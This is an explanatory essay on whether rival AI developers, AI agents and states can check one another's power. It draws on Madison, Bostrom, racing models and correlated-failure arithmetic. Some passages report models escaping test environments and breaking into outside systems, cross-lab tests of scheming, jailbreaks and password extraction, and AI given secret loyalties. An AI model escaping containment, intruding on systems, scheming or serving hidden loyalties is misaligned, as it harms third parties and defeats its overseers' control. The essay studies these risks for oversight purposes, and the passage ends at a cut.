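# Can AI Developers and AI Agents Keep One Another's Power in Check?

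## What does it take for one powerful actor to check another?

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and people hand a growing share of the world's work to AI agents that run on those models. Both the companies and the agents gain power as a result. Many people hope that these new holders of power will restrain each other, so that if one company, government or AI system tries to gain power that nobody could contest, the others will notice and stop it. Writers on constitutions have debated the same idea for more than two centuries, and much of what they worked out applies to AI.

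A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting without approval for each step. Humans and AI agents will make many decisions jointly, and a *hybrid actor* is a person, firm or public body whose decisions are made this way. An example is an investment fund whose agents pick trades within limits that its managers set.

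There could soon be a great many AI agents. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI how many agents the chips of the next two years could run. The longer study behind their article, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, puts the number at 33 to 171 million at any one moment, using today's most capable models. Working day and night, those agents would supply as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. These figures describe what the hardware could support, and Li and Bye leave open whether there will be enough work for that many agents. They count each continuously running session of a model as one agent, so a hundred million agents could be a hundred million sessions of four or five models, and a large part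 of the problem is whether such a population contains many actors or only a few.

### Competition, balance, checks and separation

Discussions of mutual restraint tend to conflate four ideas, but an AI industry could have any one of them without the others.

Companies in a competitive market want the same customers. This pushes them to keep prices low and quality high, since dissatisfied customers can leave. But competition doesn't give one company the power to stop another from doing anything, and when a misuse of power pleases customers or investors, the company responsible gains an advantage over its competitors.

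A balance of power is a situation in which no actor can overpower the others combined. It can exist without rules, as it can between sovereign states that have no common law. It also does not guarantee protection for anyone weaker than the actors in the balance. Five companies that prevent one another from dominating might each still exploit their own users.

Checks and balances are rules. In *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2013) describes the principle that one body ordinarily needs another's agreement before it can act, so the other can refuse. Barber's *Checks and Balances* uses the phrase more narrowly, for devices such as the veto and impeachment that keep the branches of government from encroaching on each other's authority.

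Separation of powers assigns the making, execution and judging of rules to different bodies. Waldron argues that this division has value beyond allowing those bodies to restrain each other. Before the state may act against a person, a legislature has to lay down a general rule for everybody, and a court has to find that the person's conduct falls under it. Waldron supports this partly with an argument from John Locke that lawmakers who must live under their own laws have a reason not to make oppressive ones. They lose that reason if they also control how the laws are applied, because they can then shift the burdens away from themselves. A developer that writes its own safety rules, judges whether a new model breaks them and then decides whether to release it is in the position Locke worried about, however many competitors it has.

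However, Liberty Fund's *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, by the constitutional historian M.J.C. Vile, concludes that separation alone has "uniformly failed" to support a stable political system, which is why modern constitutions combine it with checks. This requires the branches' powers to overlap somewhat. The US Senate can block a presidential appointment only because it shares in what looks like executive business. Critics of the US Constitution objected to this mixing. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Separation of Powers with Checks and Balances* quotes the reply of James Madison, one of the Constitution's chief drafters, that liberty is in danger where the same hands hold the *whole* power of two branches, but that partial influence of one branch on another is harmless.

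### Madison's argument

The classic account of how mutual restraint works is *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay from February 1788. Both James Madison and Alexander Hamilton claimed to have written it, but internal evidence points to Madison. The essay opens by arguing that written boundaries between the parts of government had proved inadequate, so the government's structure would have to make each part keep the others in their places.

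Madison argues that each department needs "a will of its own". Its members should therefore have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and they should not depend on the others for their pay. Beyond this independence, the people who run a department also need the constitutional means to resist encroachment and a personal motive for doing so. Madison writes that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". An officeholder who loses something personally when the office loses power will defend the office. Madison remarks that men would need no government if they were angels, and this arrangement doesn't require anyone in it to be good.

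Madison acknowledges that the branches of government are not equally strong, and that in a republic the legislature is the strongest. His remedy is to divide the legislature into two houses, elected differently and connected as little as possible, and to strengthen the weaker executive.

All of this is secondary in the essay. Dependence on the people is "the primary controul on the government", and the rivalry of departments is one of the "auxiliary precautions" that experience has shown to be necessary. The analogy with AI companies is weakest here. Madison's departments all draw their authority from one public, under one constitution that defines what each may do. Companies draw theirs from owners and customers, and no founding document divides tasks among them. Without public control, rivalry between developers would lack the primary check that Madison meant it to supplement.

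### Five conditions for a working check

In this argument, a check is an actor's ability to detect, block or punish another's misuse of power. It works only if five conditions hold at the same time. Madison states four of them more or less outright and only hints at the fifth, the need for information.

*Comparable capability.* An actor cannot check another that can easily overpower it. Madison's standard is that the provision for defense be "commensurate to the danger of attack", which does not require equality. One way to meet it is to split the strongest party, as when a legislature is divided into two chambers. Weaker parties can also combine. Computing power is a rough measure of capability in AI, and Epoch AI finds that most of it probably lies outside the leading developers, though they may capture a much larger share within a few years.

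*Independence.* Madison was willing to let other branches appoint judges because he thought permanent tenure would soon destroy any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. On this view, a watcher is independent if it no longer needs anything from the actor it watches. AI adds a complication, because two companies with shared origins may make the same mistakes even when neither has any hold over the other.

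One actor can check another only if it has information about what the other is doing. Madison comes closest to this point when he remarks that private interest can serve as a "centinel" over public rights. He could be brief because a legislature that oversteps usually does so by passing a law, and laws are public. By contrast, a company's shareholders can sell their shares or vote out the directors, but without an outside auditor they may not know that they should. The public record on AI agents is less complete than a set of audited accounts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documented the design, capabilities and safety features of 30 leading agents and reported that the field's complexity, rapid change and inconsistent documentation obstruct both researchers and policymakers.

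To check another actor, a powerful actor needs a motive as well as the ability. Congress can impeach and remove executive officials and judges, but whether it does depends on what its members want. Madison expected legislators to defend the legislature. But party loyalty can conflict with loyalty to an institution, and Waldron, drawing on the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, notes that legislators and executive officials of the same party may undo the separation of powers by working together. A rival company's motive is just as uncertain. It gains when a competitor loses customers, but it may gain nothing from stopping a practice it would like to adopt itself.

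A powerful actor can check another only if it has the means to act in time. A president can veto a bill before it takes effect, whereas impeachment comes after the act, when the damage may be past repair. But Madison doubted that an absolute veto would be safe or even sufficient, because a president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The Constitution instead provides a veto that two-thirds of both houses can override, one of the checks described in the encyclopedia entry *Separation of Powers*. Madison's doubt also applies to any check on an AI developer that consists of a single drastic act, such as cutting off all its computing power. Regulators may also struggle to keep up with AI's growth. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in one year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a regulator that takes a year to reach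 a decision could be ruling on an industry several times the size of the one it investigated.

Strengthening one of these conditions can weaken another. An inspector who works inside a company sees far more than an outsider does, but depends on the company for that access. Two equally strong rivals are well placed to restrain each other, but each has good commercial reasons to hide its work from the other. Assessing a proposal to strengthen one condition therefore requires examining its effects on the others.

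### Four places for a check

Madison thought the American system offered "a double security" because the state and federal governments would control each other while each also controlled itself. The AI industry has more layers, and there can be a check in any of four places.

One AI company can check another, for example by exposing a dangerous flaw in its model or refusing to supply the company. Inside a company, a board can dismiss an executive, a safety team may have the authority to delay a release, and employees can refuse to take part. One AI agent can review another's work and raise an alarm. The public or the state can check all of these actors from outside, through courts, regulators, elections and customers' choices.

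A check in one place doesn't replace a check in another. For example, strong rivalry between companies doesn't limit each chief executive's power over their own company, and a well-governed company can still face a reckless competitor.

Madison defended a large republic by arguing that it would contain "so many separate descriptions of citizens" that an unjust majority could hardly form. Size helped only because it brought a variety of interests. A large number of AI agents would offer the same protection only if they differed in the relevant ways, and sessions of one model might not differ in those ways.

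### One dominant actor or several

Mutual checks require a *multipolar* world, in which several actors have comparable power. In a *unipolar* world, one actor dominates. The distinction entered the AI debate largely through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of that debate takes place, defines a scenario as multipolar if no single AI or agent takes over the world. This definition is looser because it can include worlds where one company is far ahead of all the others.

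In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, so a singleton can have many internal checks.

The main reason to want a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems. Independent powers can find themselves in an arms race that none of them wants and none can quit on its own, and a single authority could end it. The main reason against is that a singleton may turn out to be bad, and its failures would affect the whole civilization. When one state among many adopts ruinous policies, others may overtake it or intervene, its people can emigrate, and better-run neighbors show what reform could look like. Under a singleton,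 these remedies are unavailable because there are no other independent states. A bad singleton might also last forever, if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Madison objected to protecting minorities through a hereditary or self-appointed authority for a similar reason, that a power independent of society may side with the oppressors or turn on everyone.

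Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton would more likely than not emerge eventually. One route to it is a decisive strategic advantage, which *Superintelligence* describes as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In 2014 Katja Grace led an online discussion, *Superintelligence 7*, of whether anyone could gain such a lead. One participant suggested that the United States might have done so in 1945 by using its first atomic bombs against Soviet cities. Another doubted this, since the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and most of its manufacturing. Grace replied that even if the country could have dominated the world that way, any small group inside the project would have found it hard to do the same. In that scenario, a check inside an organization still works after the check between powers has failed.

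In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said he thought a company that came to dominate the economy would be much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with seizing the world's resources. On this view, a developer's lead over its rivals matters less than its lead over the state. Christiano made an exception for a sudden change that others had failed to anticipate. If AI research capacity quickly went from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He thought this was unlikely, and even less likely if people communicated clearly about what was coming. AI systems that do the research to develop their own successors are an obvious possible cause of such a change.

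## Do rival AI companies restrain one another today?

No AI developer is currently so far ahead that it can ignore the others. That meets the first condition for a check, comparable capability, but rivals also need information about one another, a motive to intervene and the means to do it. Rivals can restrain a company by attracting its customers, exposing faults in its products, hiring its employees and drawing it into competing over safety.

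### How close the leaders are

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, scored 174. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Anthropic's five-point lead equaled roughly four months of progress. The lead lasted about a week before OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2, as Epoch AI reported on November 17. The two models top the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

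The lead had changed before. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in an earlier reading of the index, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used a different benchmark, with 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering. They thought Google's Gemini 4 Neon was much improved and Fable 5.2 was smart but expensive.

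The leaders are therefore close enough for one company's experts to understand and test another's products, and most customers have an alternative. But public scores cover only the models that outsiders can test, so a company that kept its strongest model for its own researchers could be further ahead than those scores show.

### Customers and employees

Customers punish companies for problems that they can see and that affect them. Kan and colleagues remark that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, and buyers can take those tasks to other strong models. That limits what Anthropic can charge, but it does little to stop a company from selling a model that willingly helps its buyers with cyberattacks. Customers who want a safer model also have to be able to recognize one, and finding the most important faults often takes a specialist.

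AI companies are also one another's customers, so they can refuse to supply a rival. In 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. TechBriefly reports that Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. So AI companies have a way to restrain one another, but in this case Anthropic used it to protect its business.

Employees know more than customers do, and companies compete hard to hire them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and criticized AI labs for moving too fast toward superintelligence. *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), a report from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻, describes his resignation as the trigger for that month's public argument over AI risk. During that argument, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown and OpenAI's backed stronger safety measures. So one departure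 may have shifted the debate. A departure does less to restrain the company itself, because the work continues with one fewer critic, and if the critic joins a competitor, the competitor speeds up.

### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests.

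One group of tests measured whether a model sticks to its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. For example, OpenAI gave Claude a secret password and then asked for a poem whose first letters would spell it out. The two Claude models and o3 all scored perfectly on the password tests, and on a harder version the Claude models matched or slightly beat OpenAI's best. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's trained-in safeguards, though errors by the automatic grader explained part of the gap.

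The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of factual questions when they had no web access. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. OpenAI also tested for scheming, where a model deceives people to pursue its own aim. In those tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, while Opus 4 did worse when allowed to reason before answering.

Anthropic, in turn, tested OpenAI's models and found that they could improve at resisting misuse and avoiding sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI replied that these findings generally matched its existing research priorities. It also found the less familiar scenarios useful, including Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing.

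The exercise improved detection a little. Heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* points out that the two reports aren't directly comparable because each company used its own procedures. OpenAI warned against sweeping claims, partly because testers had originally developed some of the prompts to defeat OpenAI's own models. Both companies tested only models that were already public, so neither could have prevented a dangerous release. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) reports that the co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, considered this kind of collaboration increasingly important.

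The exercise has apparently not been repeated, although The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had come close. According to a Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would have been legally binding. It would have given each company access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and each would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, relays a report that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons after it reached the contract stage.

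Ehsan suggests some obstacles to cross-testing. A tester learns where a competitor's model breaks, which companies normally guard as a trade secret. A tester can also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. And if a rival warns a company in writing and the company releases the model anyway, anyone harmed can show in court that the company knew of the danger. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly can't stay voluntary, since the first company to accept it takes on a legal risk that the others avoid. But that same risk would give companies a reason to heed a rival's warning, which they could otherwise ignore.

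Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI as part of SpaceX, proposed in July 2026 that competitors get a week or two with each new model before its release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The government would step in only if a company failed to address a problem that a rival had flagged. Musk doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a model is fit for release. In September he added that the leading Chinese companies could also take part. Musk's company does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Forum's members currently share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but not unreleased models.

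His proposal would give rivals information and a chance to act in time, but their motives are less reliable. A company gains when a competitor's release is delayed, so it has a reason to exaggerate a fault. It also has a reason to stay quiet about a fault its own model shares, or to go easy on a competitor that will soon test its models. Ehsan worries that two dominant labs certifying each other would raise barriers to smaller companies without making anyone much safer.

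The leading companies have already sided with each other against other developers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes them arguing together for more scrutiny of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic argues that a developer can't withdraw such a model or update its safeguards after release. Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep smaller competitors out. Both could be right, because a rule can address a real danger and also protect the companies that asked for it from competition.

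By September, OpenAI was discussing safety measures with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust exemption, according to IT之家's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026).

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that the company was founded partly on the idea that competition can make the whole industry safer. He calls this the "Race to the Top", by which he means that one company shows a responsible practice is possible, and market-like forces then push other companies to copy it. He distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

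Amodei's example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some practice it was known for. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and he says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect. Published safety research influences competitors more directly, since they can adopt it themselves.

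This mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't require rivals to mean well. It requires only that good researchers are scarce and can see the practice in question from outside. It therefore does little to encourage precautions that outsiders can't see. A company can win recruits by publishing a safety policy, but a candidate comparing two offers can't easily tell a rigorous internal review from a perfunctory one. Amodei's evidence is also mostly his own experience as head of the company that his account portrays favorably.

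Outside evaluation, a recent practice, offers a way to test his account. In autumn 2026 Amodei proposed that developers admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and a later accord between the White House and the industry recommended similar steps. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators, though questions remain about the science and the evaluators' independence.

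OpenAI and Anthropic both became more cautious after their models broke into outside systems, so it's hard to tell how much of this apparent race to the top was imitation and how much was alarm at the incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, after the company had accidentally left them connected to the internet. Both companies then slowed some releases or gave selected partners access first, and OpenAI paused some work, but *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) notes that neither stopped.

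Amodei also concedes a tension in the strategy. A company can push its competitors toward better practices more effectively when it leads, but to lead it has to build more capable models, which speeds up the whole field. He believes that Anthropic's record justifies this tradeoff and says that the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. A skeptic could accept all of that and still think the added speed did more harm than the good practices did good. This disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe how the past six years would have gone without Anthropic.

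### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company can also restrain a powerful institution by refusing to work for it. Anthropic tried this with the US government when it sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense work.

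OpenAI gave the government an alternative. In February 2026, within hours of the Pentagon saying it would take this step, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement respected the same two concerns, and he asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. However, the contract language OpenAI published allowed use for all lawful purposes and tied the limits to existing law and Pentagon policy. Anthropic had wanted limits that would hold even if the law and the policy changed.

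The courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. As of mid-November the appeals court's ruling stood.

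Rivalry mostly undercut Anthropic's refusal, because the Pentagon needed only one willing supplier. The more rivals there are, the harder it is to deny a government some use of AI, since every capable company has to refuse. But more rivals also make a company's faults more likely to be exposed, because only one of them has to notice and speak up.

Other parts of the market gave Anthropic some support. Its app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps the weekend after the dispute became public, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief backing it. A company with many other customers can also survive losing a powerful one, while a firm that depends on defense contracts might not.

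Whether the outcome counts as a failure depends on whose power needed checking. People who fear surveillance and autonomous weapons will see a government that looked for a more compliant supplier, while those who think an elected government should decide how its military fights will see competition that kept a private company from dictating terms to the state. The appeals court's majority worried about a developer's control over a product that the armed forces depend on, and that control would be greater if there were only one supplier.

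### Will there still be several leading companies?

All of this assumes that several companies stay near the front. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, predicts that the industry will become less competitive because the supply chain, the costs of development and the belief that bigger models are better all favor large, established companies. The paper supports competition partly because an industry that isn't a "digital monoculture" can better withstand surprises.

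A financial crash could speed up consolidation among AI companies. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings Institution), Wheeler (2026) warns that a bust like the one that hit American railroads in the 1890s could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Many overbuilt railroads went bankrupt in that decade, and financiers such as J.P. Morgan reorganized them into a few large systems. The public kept using the tracks, but shippers had fewer companies to choose from.

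Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* is more pessimistic about who would benefit afterward. It argues that today's AI boom lacks the structural conditions that spread the gains of earlier booms widely, so the gains may not spread this time, whether the infrastructure's owners prosper or a bust consolidates them. The main exception it identifies is open-weight models, which could outlast the companies that paid for them and which new competitors could build on, if regulation allows it. OpenAI and Anthropic's campaign for more scrutiny of such models could therefore affect how many rivals either company faces.

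Consolidation may take several years to reach the largest platforms, according to the consultants interviewed for Fierce Network's *Frenzied investment in AI is headed toward mass consolidation*. They expect it to start with small start-ups, followed by the specialist cloud companies.

### One project or several

Some people propose that Western countries, in practice the United States, centralize the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Governments could merge the existing projects or close all but the leading one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they present as a rough research note.

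A single AI project would have no Western competitor to hurry it, although teams inside it might compete, and regulation could also slow a race among several companies. Competition has benefits too, because it gives companies a reason to scrutinize competitors' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

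The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American computing power could lengthen the US lead and leave time to slow down later. But China might centralize in response or try harder to steal the technology, and a large bureaucratic project might innovate less. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment.

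Hadshar and Davidson are more confident about the effects on power, and argue that a single project would make a coup easier. It would have more resources than any company has now, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its wrongdoing. It would be easier to give its AI *secret loyalties*, hidden dispositions to serve one person or group, because fewer people could detect them. The project would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so everyone else might have to use worse ones. It would probably also be closer to the government, because the president and other officials would not have to divide their limited attention among several projects.

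The designers of a single project could compensate for some of this. They could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access, forbid it to lobby or buy media companies, and require it to publish its risk analyses. But a powerful project could drop these rules when they became inconvenient, whereas a company must compete to survive.

Their third consideration is security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Instead of creating a single project, the government could require every company to have strong security.

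They find it very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, but guess that it would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They think it matters more to make either arrangement a good one than to choose between them.

Their guess is most convincing if AI systems will do what their owners want, because then it matters most who the owners are. It is less convincing if any advanced AI has a substantial chance of being misaligned and a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe. Each additional project is then another chance to build that system, and competition between the owners would do little to help. Events since 2024 also give only modest support to the hope that rivals will scrutinize one another, since the known cases of cross-testing are one pilot and one abandoned contract.

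### When knowing a rival's progress makes things worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the worry about racing mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one affects the outcome. Each team's skill is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level the winner chose. If the AI is not safe, the result is a disaster for everyone.

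The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0, a team is equally happy whichever team wins safely, and at *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

In the resulting equilibrium, no team would gain by changing its strategy alone. The strategies depend on what the teams know. If none of the *n* teams knows any team's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*). A team that knows only its own skill, *c*, chooses *c*/(*ne* − *e* + 1). If all the teams know everyone's skill, the leader chooses Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. (Safety can't exceed 1 in any of these cases.) A leader with a small lead chooses a low safety level because the runner-up could otherwise overtake it by cutting safety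 a little more.

The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is total (*e* = 1) and skill matters twice as much as risk-taking (μ = 2).

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and enmity between them is very low. A larger field is then likely to have a more skilled leader, who can win without giving up as much safety. Lower enmity also reduces risk, so safety may depend partly on how companies feel about one another's success.

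Surprisingly, information can make disaster more likely. Teams take the fewest risks when they know neither their own skill nor their rivals', because a team that may already be ahead has less reason to gamble. But knowing rivals' skill as well as one's own doesn't always make things worse. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is zero when the teams know neither skill, 56 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when each knows both.

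This conflicts with using transparency as a check, since the companies and Epoch AI publish the kind of comparison that makes the leader in the model skimp on safety, and close scores mean a small Δ. But teams in the model can use what they learn only to adjust their own safety. They can't punish a reckless rival, agree to slow down or call in a regulator, which are the responses transparency is supposed to make possible. Real companies also compete repeatedly, for customers as well as to finish first, and one that caused a smaller accident along the way would suffer for it.

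The model is most useful for separating information about rivals' caution, which a company may be able to act on, from information about their progress, which may simply make it hurry. Musk's plan would reveal both, because anyone who tests an unreleased AI model for two weeks will discover how good it is. The contract that OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned would have revealed little about progress because it covered only models already on sale, but its warnings would therefore have come after release. An outside evaluator could report on an unreleased model's safety without telling competitors how capable it is, provided that the evaluator can keep that secret and doesn't depend on the company it is judging.

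## How independent are companies with the same origins?

An outside evaluator with no obligations to a company may still miss the same flaws the company missed, because their staff trained in the same places or their tools run on similar models. *Correlated failure* occurs when supposedly independent checkers fail in the same cases for a common reason. The leading AI developers share people and ideas that could cause it, and they also share suppliers and investors.

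### A small family of founders

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI followed in December 2015, partly because its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, did not want Google alone to control the most powerful AI. OpenAI's first research director, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google, and so did Dario Amodei, who joined in 2016. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic. Lercher (2026) counts seven founders in *7 frustrierte Ex-OpenAI-Angestellte gehen an die Börse*.

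Later companies came from the same circle. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and launched xAI in 2023 with researchers from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Suleyman now leads AI at Microsoft.

These people took ideas with them as well as skills. Most of them believed that ever larger neural networks would lead to AI that matches or surpasses people, that such AI could be catastrophic, and that careful people should therefore build it before careless ones did. They also drew on the same research. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and a joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI on human judgments of its behavior. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling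 laws, formulas that predict how a model improves with size, data and computing power. Four of those researchers later co-founded Anthropic.

Companies that share these beliefs can still argue fiercely over which of them is careful enough, but they are badly placed to check the beliefs themselves. If it is a mistake for safety-minded people to build the technology they fear, a company founded on the belief that they should build it has little reason to say so.

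### Shared suppliers and investors

The developers also depend on a few of the same firms. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's AI chips and the ones Google and Amazon design for themselves. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the world's computing power for AI, and by the end of 2025 each had a financial stake in at least one developer whose models competed with its own.

Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by November 2024, and a year later it signed a $38 billion cloud contract with OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer since 2019, held about 27 percent of the company after its restructuring in October 2025. The next month Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025 and agreed that October to supply it with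 up to a million AI chips. Later funding has probably changed these percentages, and Anthropic's planned stock market listing would change them again.

An investor with shares in two rivals gains little when one exposes an expensive flaw in the other, and might discourage such exposure without ever giving an order. So far this concern is based more on incentives than on recorded misconduct. Shared suppliers could also be useful, since a cloud company that serves several developers could require the same precautions of all of them. But somebody would then have to check the cloud company, which could favor one customer or give in to a government that wanted another cut off.

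### What a shared blind spot costs

Correlated failures can do more damage than people might expect. Suppose three auditors examine AI models before release, and each misses a serious flaw 20 percent of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of cases.

Now suppose that in 10 percent of cases the flaw lies in a blind spot that all the auditors share. Each auditor still misses 20 percent overall, so in the remaining cases each misses a fraction *q*, where 0.1 + 0.9*q* = 0.2, which makes *q* about 11 percent. All three auditors miss the flaw in 0.1 + 0.9*q*³ of cases, or about 10.1 percent, more than twelve times as often as before.

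| Number of auditors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% |

A fourth similar auditor barely helps, and no number of them could bring the rate below 10 percent. Adding an auditor with unrelated weaknesses to the original three would cut the rate from 10.1 to about 2 percent if it also missed 20 percent of flaws. Even if it missed half of all flaws, the rate would fall to about 5 percent, so a weaker auditor with unrelated weaknesses can help more than a better one that shares the others' weaknesses. Developers couldn't detect the problem from the auditors' individual records, because each auditor misses 20 percent of flaws whether or not its weaknesses are shared.

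In the blind-spot case, any two auditors' misses have a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Researchers have measured similar correlations among real AI models.

### Do rival companies' models make the same mistakes?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

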